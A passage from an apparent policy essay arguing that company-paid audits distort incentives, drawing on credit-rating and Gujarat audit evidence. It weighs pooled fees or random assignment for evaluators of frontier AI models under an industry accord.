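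The researchers also cite work on credit ratings, where one agency charged the companies it rated and another charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. So who pays seems to influence even large firms that depend on their reputations. In 2013, the researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. Because hardly anyone has tried the alternative, the survival of company-paid audits is weak evidence that they work as well.

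AI auditors do not yet have the institutions that the reply relies on. The accord sets no qualifications, so an auditor has no licence to lose. Liability will be harder to arrange than in accounting, where shareholders can calculate their losses. Wrongly judging a model safe might have no visible consequences for years, and neither an audit firm nor a developer could pay for a catastrophe.

Copying Gujarat would be difficult too. The state had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them specialise in a single risk. Random assignment would achieve little with so few. Pooling the fees would be easier. The six companies in the accord could pay into a common fund and let somebody else hire the evaluators, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic has already said it would prefer this kind of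 arrangement.
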